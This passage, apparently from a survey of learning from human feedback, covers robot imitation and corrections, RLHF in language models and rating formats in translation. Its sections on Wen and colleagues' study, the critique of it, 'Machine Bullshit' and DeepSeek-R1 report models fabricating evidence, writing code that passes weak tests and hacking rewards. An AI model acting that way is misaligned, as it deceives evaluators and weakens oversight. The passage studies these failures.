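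Cars trained with ordinary DAgger did better here than cars trained on plain demonstrations, stopping an average of 24.8 units from the ball rather than 28.2 (p = .01). The result with the blocks therefore does not hold for every task. Participants used a steering wheel both to drive and to label, which may have made labelling easier than it was with a mouse and a video.

MIND MELD needs tasks with known best answers, and it assumes that a person's style stays the same. It also treats any departure from the planning program as an error. If a driver swings wide around obstacles because they like the extra room, MIND MELD would "correct" that preference along with their slow reactions.

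Another option is to tell people about their errors, which restores some of the information that labellers lack. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot gave its teachers feedback, and their demonstrations improved on both kinds of error (p < .001). The robot also learned new tasks better as a result (p = .045).

### A push that changes more than one thing

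People who push a robot arm can feel and see the result immediately. They start from what the robot was already doing, as they would when editing a text, and the robot can treat the change as evidence about what they want. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table. The person pushes the arm down, but the push also tilts the cup.

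Their robot's reward is again a weighted sum of features, such as height and cup angle, with weights $\theta$. After a push, the robot compares the features of the corrected path $\xi_h$ with those of its planned path $\xi_r$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r))$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot learns. Under this rule, the robot learns to carry the cup lower, but it also mistakenly learns that the person likes it tilted. Lowering the rationality coefficient $\beta$ would only make it learn both lessons more slowly. If the arm tends to tilt whenever somebody pushes it down, repeated pushes will reinforce the mistake.

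Losey and colleagues' solution was to update only the feature that the push changed most. In a simulation where the person accidentally pulled the cup towards their own body, this reduced the average number of moments at which they had to correct the robot from 5.24 to 3.56. The two rules worked equally well when the simulated person made no errors.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm with seven joints. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the learned reward closer to the intended one (p < .0001). When only the height was wrong, updating one feature at a time limited unintended changes to the angle, but the robot learned the height less accurately (p < .001). One possible reason is that a clumsy push can tilt the cup more than it lowers it, so the robot learns from the accidental tilt and ignores the intended change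 in height. In both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. The robot's paths during the task were about equally good overall under either rule.

Both rules treat each push as a separate event, but people often need several pushes to make one change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) found that people conveyed their aims best when the robot interpreted the pushes as a sequence.

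### Taking over during the run

A robot can also learn from a person who takes control when the robot gets into trouble and hands control back afterwards. These interventions cover the unfamiliar situations that plain demonstrations miss, and the person sees the effect of every action. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the learner records the expert's actions only while the expert is in control.

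Kelly and colleagues also objected to how DAgger shares control. The original version can let the expert's action take effect some of the time, at random, to keep early attempts from going too badly wrong. To a driver, this feels like a steering wheel that responds late, which tends to make people overcorrect. In a simulated driving task, DAgger became less stable in later rounds, when the human's actions took effect less often. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the human's labels had got worse.

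Kelly and colleagues also trained a real car to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained on demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the takeover policy did neither. They used only five test layouts and caution against reading much into the numbers.

Takeovers may also suit the way people prefer to teach. In an online study, *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024), people watched videos of a salad-making robot and could either rate its behaviour as good or bad or tell it how to move. They tended to give instructions when the robot had made a mistake and ratings when it had succeeded. DAgger, by contrast, requires a person to supply an action at every moment, even when the robot is doing well.

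Recent work has focused on the quality of takeovers. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) points out that a full takeover causes an abrupt change when control switches, which then becomes part of the training data. It instead keeps the policy running while the person adds small corrections by hand. Combined with a policy that also senses force, this did better than full takeovers on both tasks tested. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that takeovers will vary in quality on humanoid robots, which are harder to control remotely. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lets an operator step in at any time but filters poor corrections out of the training data.

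The person's timing matters too. Kelly and colleagues note that their method doesn't suit tasks where people can't spot danger and react quickly. Many newer systems therefore request help automatically. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of the handover as a key factor in how useful the person's actions are for training.

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, built such a system for a two-armed robot. It compares the current camera images and the robot's planned movements with those from successful runs, and calls the operator when they repeatedly fail to match. The operator's control arms move along with the robot's, so the operator can start correcting without first lining them up. While the operator works, the policy keeps making plans, and it regains control once those plans match successful runs again.

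In tests on real tasks, this led to higher success after retraining than letting operators decide when to step in. It also took less of their time, and much less time than collecting extra full demonstrations. The system keeps takeovers only from successful runs, which removes some bad corrections but not clumsy ones that happened to work. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports a similar saving on five tasks with a single robot arm. Compared with an earlier method that combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning, it raised average success by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57%.

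None of these comparisons includes people labelling videos afterwards, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from letting people see the effects of their actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists labelling, requests for help and human takeovers as three options with different trade-offs between coverage, safety and expert effort. Some methods also learn from periods when the operator leaves the robot alone, although these are as hard to interpret as silence in a critique.

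## Writing answers compared with judging them in language-model training

A language model that copies human-written answers well ends up roughly as good as the writers. Because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write, a model trained on their comparisons of answers can become better than the writers. It stops improving, or gets worse, where people can't tell which answer is better.

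Suppose human writers put a false statement into one summary in five. A model that imitates them perfectly does the same. Now suppose the model writes two summaries at a time and an annotator picks one. In 4% of pairs both summaries contain a false statement, and in 32% exactly one does. If the annotator picks the accurate summary in 80% of those mixed pairs, the chosen summary contains a false statement 10.4% of the time, and training on such choices lowers the model's error rate. If the annotator can't tell the difference, the rate stays at 20%. If the false statement makes a summary more attractive, so that annotators pick it in 60% of mixed pairs, the rate rises to 23.2%, and further training raises it more.

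Imitation can improve on individual writers a little. A model that always chooses the most likely wording drops mistakes that only a few writers make, but it keeps the habits that most share.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Many people end a long post with their own short summary, and the researchers kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They used these summaries as demonstrations, and trained one set of models only to imitate them.

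For the other set, paid annotators compared pairs of summaries. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the original. The full dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. A reward model learned to predict the choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the imitation model to maximise

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

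Here $r$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_0$ is the imitation model it started from. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the imitation model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Annotators preferred the summaries of a comparison-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times larger. For a comparison-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65%, even after the researchers controlled for the greater length of its summaries. On a seven-point scale, 45% of that model's summaries got full marks. An imitation model of the same size got full marks on 20% of its summaries, close to the 23% for the posters' summaries it was trained to copy.

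Some of the weakness of imitation training came from its loss function, which, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing the wrong synonym. Training on comparisons also introduced errors. When the researchers weakened the penalty in an earlier version of the system, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences. The annotators still recognised the bad summaries, so the errors came from the reward model.

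The comparison was also uneven, because the posters were adding a line or two to their own stories, while the judges had training, detailed instructions and regular feedback from the researchers. Human-written reference summaries can be easy to beat. On a standard set of news articles, annotators preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their study does not show how well a model would do if it imitated careful writers.

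### Contractors who wrote and ranked

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a fair comparison, because the same team of about 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare. The researchers trained GPT-3 first on the written answers and then on the rankings, and called the result InstructGPT.

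Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the largest model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. Other annotators, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it. But InstructGPT was trained on rankings in addition to demonstrations, and the rankings covered more prompts, so the 73% includes the benefit of that extra data. OpenAI had also chosen the contractors partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs, which is a judging skill. Neither OpenAI study gives a clean estimate of how much better people are at judging than at writing.

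### Unsupported statements in human-written dialogue

When people make things up in the replies they write for training, the model learns to do so too. In several public datasets, crowdworkers chatted about a topic using a short text that was supposed to inform their replies. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists check 200 replies from each of three such datasets. They then trained three models, GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL, on each dataset and had the linguists check the models' replies in the same way. GPT-2 is a general language model, DoHA has a separate mechanism for reading the text, and CTRL has extra training signals that steer it towards what the text supports. The table shows how many replies were at least partly unsupported.

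| Dataset | Human-written | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues counted anything that the text did not support, including opinions, feelings and true facts from elsewhere, so these figures do not show that most of the replies were false. More than half of the unsupported replies were personal remarks. A person who says they loved a film has made no mistake, but a model that copies the remark is wrong because it has never watched anything. The method wrongly assumes that behaviour that suits the person who produced it also suits the system, as it does with drivers who want a gentler ride when they are passengers.

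Most of the models were also worse than the people they learned from. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 19.7% of human replies were entirely unsupported, compared with 66.0% of GPT-2's. The writers can't be responsible for that increase. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes, including a loss that forces the model to give some probability to every example, however poor, but did not test them. CTRL was the one clear exception, but 42% of its Wizard of Wikipedia replies were "uncooperative", mostly because they copied chunks of the text without responding to the other speaker.

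### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Comparisons can filter out invented facts only if annotators notice them. The main OpenAI results could not show whether annotators and evaluators missed the same errors, because the researchers measured success by the same kind of human judgment they had trained on. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore chose two tasks with known answers and checked people's judgments against those answers.

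In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators judged 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the output came from before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct decisions.

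For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and another on a general reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They had too little human data to do the same for programming. In a pilot, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with the students' judgments at 0.59, almost as well as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

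| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before RLHF. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. Readers still took the full three minutes, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that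 passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's attempt was more readable and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and people mistook wrong answers for correct ones far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. But evaluators judged one output at a time, so their error rates do not show how well they would have judged two answers side by side.

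### The dispute over Wen's results

Researchers including Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems in the code while trying to extend this work, and described them in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The policy saw only part of the story, because the code cut each one to 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

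They then repeated the general-reward experiment with the full story, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original set-up. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then it did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompt must also have mattered. They did not repeat the human study or the other two experiments, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

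Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with limited time can't check long texts either. This reasonably describes some annotation work, but the evaluators in their study had the passage and three minutes to search it. The reward model had much less information than the people it stood in for, and according to the critics, the paper did not mention this.

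The measurements of human error still hold, since people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models, because the training set-up left persuasion as almost the only way to earn more reward. The critics accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top score, while empty rhetoric, half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims all became more common on a test about marketplace products.

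### More time and more expertise

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so their study doesn't show how much more time or skill would have helped. The time limit may have mattered in their reading task, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. The task's official answers come from groups of three to five people with no time limit, while the timed evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the outputs even before RLHF. Judging is easier than writing when the faults are visible in the answer, as with a clumsy summary of a short post. But to judge whether a claim about a long story is true, the evaluator has to read the story, which is most of the work of answering the question.

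Adding judges helps if their errors are random. Stiennon and colleagues found that individual annotators agreed with researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. But majority voting can increase errors when judges tend to make the same error. Suppose each evaluator in the reading task independently accepts any given wrong answer at the average rate in the table. Before training with the task-specific reward, a majority of three would have accepted 37% of wrong answers, compared with 41% for one person. After training, the majority would have accepted 72%, compared with 65% for one person.

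Discussion had a larger effect in the summary study. Researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. The increase in agreement may overstate the gain in accuracy, since people can talk each other into the wrong answer.

Experts still disagree a good deal when they spend a long time judging. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, people who worked in the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They took over an hour on average for each comparison, yet agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 73% of the time on much simpler material, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Two professionals may also disagree without either making a mistake, because they want different things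 from a report.

Recent evidence from medicine suggests that even expert demonstrations can now limit a model. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the physicians' replies, and found that the model less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for information it needed. The evaluation covered 3,500 responses, including some from older models.

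The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria physicians wrote. Physicians' own answers scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have favoured the human writers if it favoured anyone.

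Physicians could therefore specify a better answer than physicians typically wrote, and training on comparisons makes use of this gap between judging and writing. OpenAI built both tests and ran its own models on them, and neither test measured whether patients fared better. A panel can also overlook a confident error in a well-organised reply, as Wen's evaluators did. Still, training one of these models to copy the physicians' answers would probably lower its scores.

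### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and code, laboratories can avoid both limits by letting a program check the result. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, argues in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that human examples cap a model's performance and keep it from finding better ways to reason. It trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any demonstrations of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program checked the final answers or ran the code on test cases. Attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ then received the score

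$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and training made attempts with positive scores more likely. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four attempts succeed, each scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. How far a model can go with this method depends on what it can occasionally get right by itself and on what the program can check.

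On problems from a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human competitors. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, because the reward didn't discourage either. DeepSeek began training its successor, R1, on examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for staying in one language, which readers preferred even though it slightly reduced performance.

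DeepSeek then trained R1 on general requests with a mix of checked rewards and preference-based ones. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the helpfulness preferences instead of people. It judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Human skill limits such a reward only indirectly, through what the judging model learned from people, and the reward reflects that model's mistakes instead of an annotator's.

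Other developers have trained models in similar ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo as examples, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers often use checked rewards in fine-tuning. People still decide what the program checks, so the survey's description of the approach as removing the need for human feedback is true only of individual answers. Similarly, in OpenAI's health work, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and their comments become written criteria for judging later ones.

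An automatic check can also miss the same errors as a hurried annotator. Wen's programming model received its reward from a program that ran only the two simplest tests for each problem, although the complete test sets averaged 34 tests. The model learned to write code that passed the simple tests without becoming noticeably better at solving the problems.

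## Translations scored on a five-point scale and in pairs

Most sentences have many correct translations, and no simple test covers them all, so developers who train a translation system on feedback need people to judge its output. They can ask those people to rate translations or to compare them. Many researchers assume that comparisons are easier and more reliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* by collecting both kinds of feedback on the same translations and training a system on each kind.

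Two systems translated German sentences from TED talks into English. One was a general translator and the other had extra training on talks. The researchers picked 400 sentences for which the two translations were similar in length but differed widely in how well they matched a human translation. Sixteen university students who were fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen compared them in pairs, with "no preference" as a third option. Nobody saw a correct translation, and the instructions did not explain what made a translation good. A quarter of the translations appeared twice to test whether each person judged them consistently.

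Matching the translations' lengths removed one likely source of bias, a preference for longer text, so the study could hardly have detected it.

### Agreement beyond chance

Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between people who judged the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For ratings, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores.

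| Judgments included | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, with each rater's scores standardised | 0.28 | No equivalent |
| Most disputed items dropped | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Inconsistent people dropped | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |

Agreement was low in both formats and almost identical before any adjustment. Standardising the ratings made agreement slightly higher for ratings than for comparisons, but the difference was not significant. The gap grew when the researchers dropped people who had contradicted themselves on repeated items. This larger gap is weak evidence for ratings, because few people remained and the cut-off for consistency was higher for comparisons (0.66) than for ratings (0.49). When the researchers dropped disputed items instead, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons.

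People who compared translations were also somewhat more consistent with themselves than people who rated them (average alpha 0.51 against 0.40), but the difference was not significant (p = .16). Among those who passed the filter, the average was 0.73 for the five who compared translations and 0.55 for the eight who rated them, yet the five agreed less with each other than the eight did. Random slips would have lowered people's agreement with themselves as well as with each other, so some of the disagreement probably came from steady differences in what people cared about.

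Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) cite the 0.51 and 0.39 in a later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, and conclude that the assumption that comparisons are easier was false for translation. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, since participants found comparing slightly easier, at 5.7 on a ten-point scale against 4.8 for rating.

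People had trouble with different items in each format. Those rating single translations disagreed sharply about a fluent one that left out an entire sentence of the original, and said it was hard to weigh one kind of error against another. Those comparing pairs struggled when the two translations were nearly the same. They split almost evenly over whether it was better to say that some pension plans "offered the people something" or "offered people anything" between two and 59 funds.

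In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with professional translators, who marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two. Song and colleagues converted every response into "better", "worse" or "tie", which makes the alphas easier to compare than in the 2018 study. The alphas for the three methods, in that order, were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 for Chinese to English, and 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24 for English to German.

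Choosing the better of two translations produced hardly more agreement than judging each one separately. Seeing both helped more when the translators also had to mark the errors. For Chinese to English, their consistency in marking the same error in both translations rose from 27% to 68%. Practice may explain some of this increase, because the translators had done the one-at-a-time marking a year earlier.

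### A harsh rater and a lenient rater

Suppose a lenient rater gives three translations a 3, a 4 and a 5, and a harsh rater gives the same translations a 1, a 2 and a 3. They agree on the order and on the size of each difference, but their scores are always two points apart, so the average squared difference between them, $D_o$, is 4. Two scores drawn at random from the six also have an average squared difference of 4, so alpha is 0, the value expected if both raters had scored at random.

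Standardising subtracts each rater's own average and divides by the spread (the standard deviation) of that rater's scores:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{rater's mean}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

Both raters now have scores of −1, 0 and 1, and alpha rises to 1. The same formula also corrects for raters who use more or less of the scale, so someone who answers 1, 3 and 5 gets the same standardised scores as someone who answers 2, 3 and 4.

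Comparing translations in pairs cancels out a person's leniency but not their other habits, and researchers can't correct for those habits from the clicks alone. One person may click "no preference" unless the difference is large, while another almost always picks a side. In ratings, the cautious person's scores would bunch together, and standardising would spread them out. But a "no preference" click doesn't record which translation the person was leaning towards, or whether both were good or both were terrible.

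Standardising wrongly raises a rater's scores if that rater happened to get worse translations than the others, because the low average was accurate. It also doesn't correct for raters caring about different things. In the 2018 study, it raised alpha only from 0.23 to 0.28, so differences in how raters use the scale explain a small part of the disagreement.

A much larger dataset points the same way. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and estimated a separate baseline and slope for each person:

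$$\text{score}_{ji} = \alpha_j\, \hat r_i + \beta_j$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's prediction for answer $i$, $\beta_j$ is the score that person $j$ gives an answer with zero reward, and $\alpha_j$ (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) is how many points the person adds for each unit of reward. Estimates from little data are unreliable, so when a person had given few scores, the method moved their $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ towards the average for everyone.

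Compared with one correction for everybody, this reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. That is still a large error on a 100-point scale, so most of it came from something other than harshness or leniency. Personal characteristics such as age, education and politics could not replace a person's past scores. Of six such characteristics, only gender was reliably linked to the baseline, and it explained under 2% of the variation.

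A correction with a positive slope can't change which of two answers ranks higher, and the model's accuracy at predicting choices stayed at 68.3%. The correction can still affect training because it changes the size of the rewards relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one test by Raj, training on uncorrected rewards broke down as the policy moved further from the starting model, but training on corrected rewards did not.

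### From the judgments to a trained translator

Kreutzer and colleagues next trained one reward model on the standardised, averaged ratings, using squared error, and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They compared each model's scores with translation error, which counts the changes needed to turn a translation into the human reference. Then they used each reward model to adapt the general translator to TED talks and measured the result in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with the reference.

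The researchers also ran the experiment with a program in place of people. It scored the same translations by their overlap with the reference translation, so this feedback contained no human error. The correlations in the table measure how closely the predicted rewards tracked translation error. In every case, higher rewards went with fewer errors. Before training on feedback, the translation model scored 27.0 BLEU.

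| Source of feedback | Correlation: ratings | Correlation: comparisons | BLEU: ratings | BLEU: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.13 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| People, inconsistent ones dropped | 0.23 | 0.13 | 28.1 | Not reported |
| Program | 0.26 | 0.13 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

With human feedback, ratings produced a better reward model than pairwise comparisons did, and a slightly better translator. The translator's lead was 0.3 BLEU, more than the variation between repeated training runs. The gap was no smaller when a program supplied the feedback, so human error in comparisons is a poor explanation for it. Much of the gap may come from the loss function and the rest of the training set-up.

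Several features of that set-up favoured ratings. The learner had scores for 800 translations but comparisons for only 400 pairs. The reward models were tested on ranking translations of different sentences against one another, but each comparison covered two translations of the same sentence and gave no information about how they ranked against the rest. To stop the models from memorising so few judgments, the researchers drew about four in five training batches from a separate set of 90,000 translations that a program had scored, which limited the influence of the human judgments in either format.

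Dropping inconsistent raters had nearly doubled agreement among raters, but it barely improved the reward model and did not improve the translation model, perhaps because averaging the scores of all 16 raters had already removed most of the noise. With pairwise comparisons, dropping raters made the reward model slightly worse.

The shortage of judgments mattered far more than the format. The system reached 32.5 BLEU when a program scored every new translation it produced during training. But no human judged the final translations, and BLEU doesn't reward a good translation for using different words from the reference. The translation systems were also small and predated large language models, so a gap of 0.3 BLEU between them doesn't show which format suits a chatbot.

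### Numbers and thumbs for a robot

Roboticists have often asked people for two-point ratings, on the theory that a wider scale adds more noise than information. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with 90 online workers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each move as good or bad, and half scored it from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, the same 100 played again without announcement.

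People gave the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating both times for 76.3% of clips. On the scale from 0 to 10, only 25.2% of repeat scores were identical to the first, but 77.7% were within two points. That margin makes agreement easier, but random scores would fall within it only about 40% of the time, while random thumbs ratings would match 50% of the time. The wider scale therefore did not make people much less reliable. Yu and colleagues also found no significant difference in how well the two formats tracked the quantities that common learning methods try to estimate.

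But the scores were hard for a robot to use. The learning method subtracted 5 from each score, to put zero in the middle, and treated the result as a reward. A generous person who scored every move between 6 and 10 would therefore reward even the bad ones. Yu and colleagues' alternative, STEADY, sorts each person's scores into a high group and a low group as they come in. It treats the high scores as praise and the low ones as criticism, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group.

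The researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's feedback. On a performance measure that ran from −50 to 14, policies trained with STEADY scored on average 5.1 points higher than those trained on the raw scores and 4.2 points higher than those trained on two-point ratings. The raw scores were slightly worse than two-point ratings, but the same scores worked considerably better when the researchers didn't assume that a 5 meant the same to everyone. The evidence covers one simple task, and the test data came from the study that inspired STEADY.

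Ratings can also be quicker. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* by White, Wu and colleagues (2024), 20 people averaged 14.0 ratings a minute on a two-point scale, compared with 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. Each comparison covers two clips, however, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing. When one of the researchers tried scales with two to eight levels, three to seven levels worked better than two or eight.

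White and colleagues' method learns a reward by placing boundaries between the rating levels and pulling the clips at each level towards the same predicted value. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, replaced this with a method called R4, which uses only the order of the ratings. It picks one clip from each of the $n$ levels that a person has used, ranks those clips by predicted reward, and compares each clip's rank $\hat R_i$ with its level $c_i$:

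$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\hat R_i - c_i)^2$$

Suppose somebody rated three clips bad (0), neutral (1) and good (2). If the reward model ranks them in that order, the loss is zero, however far apart the predicted rewards are. If it swaps the bad and neutral clips, the loss is 2/3. Only the order of the levels counts, so R4 would learn the same thing from the harsh and lenient raters in the earlier example.

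Eight people tried the system with a simulated arm, a simulated hopping robot or both. They could choose their own rating scale, and used from 4 to 12 levels. They often gave different ratings to clips with about the same built-in reward for the task. Some of these differences may be mistakes, but others could be legitimate preferences. For example, the instructions for the arm were to favour slow, controlled movements, which the built-in reward may have weighted differently.

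The uneven ratings did little harm. On the arm task, policies trained on human ratings did almost as well as those trained on simulated ratings that followed the built-in reward exactly. With human ratings, R4 also did better than White and colleagues' method on both tasks (p < .006). But each reward model learned from a single person, so the study did not test pooling ratings from people whose scales have different numbers of levels.

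Kharyal and colleagues also showed that, when people make errors, R4's loss on average fits the mean rating a clip would receive. R4 can therefore handle random mistakes as well as raters' private scales, but not a bias that raises a poor clip's average rating above a good one's.

### Drift and anchoring during a session

A person's scale can also change as they use it. In Yu and colleagues' study, 74 of the 90 workers had a noticeably different average the second time they saw the clips, and 48 of them became more generous. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave a thumbs up or down. The clips were identical, so the robot's behaviour can't explain the change. If the robot were learning during the session, the same drift would be easy to mistake for progress.

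Scores also depend on what came just before. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed translations that online workers had rated in batches of 100, using a slider from 0 to 100. They predicted each score from the translation's quality, estimated by averaging at least 15 reliable workers, and from the score the same worker had given just before:

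$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{quality}_t + \text{noise}$$

$\beta_1$ would be zero if the previous score had no influence. Among reliable workers it was 0.030, a small but significant bias towards the previous score, which is consistent with anchoring. Among workers who had failed the quality checks it was 0.192. For the reliable workers it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were getting used to the scale.

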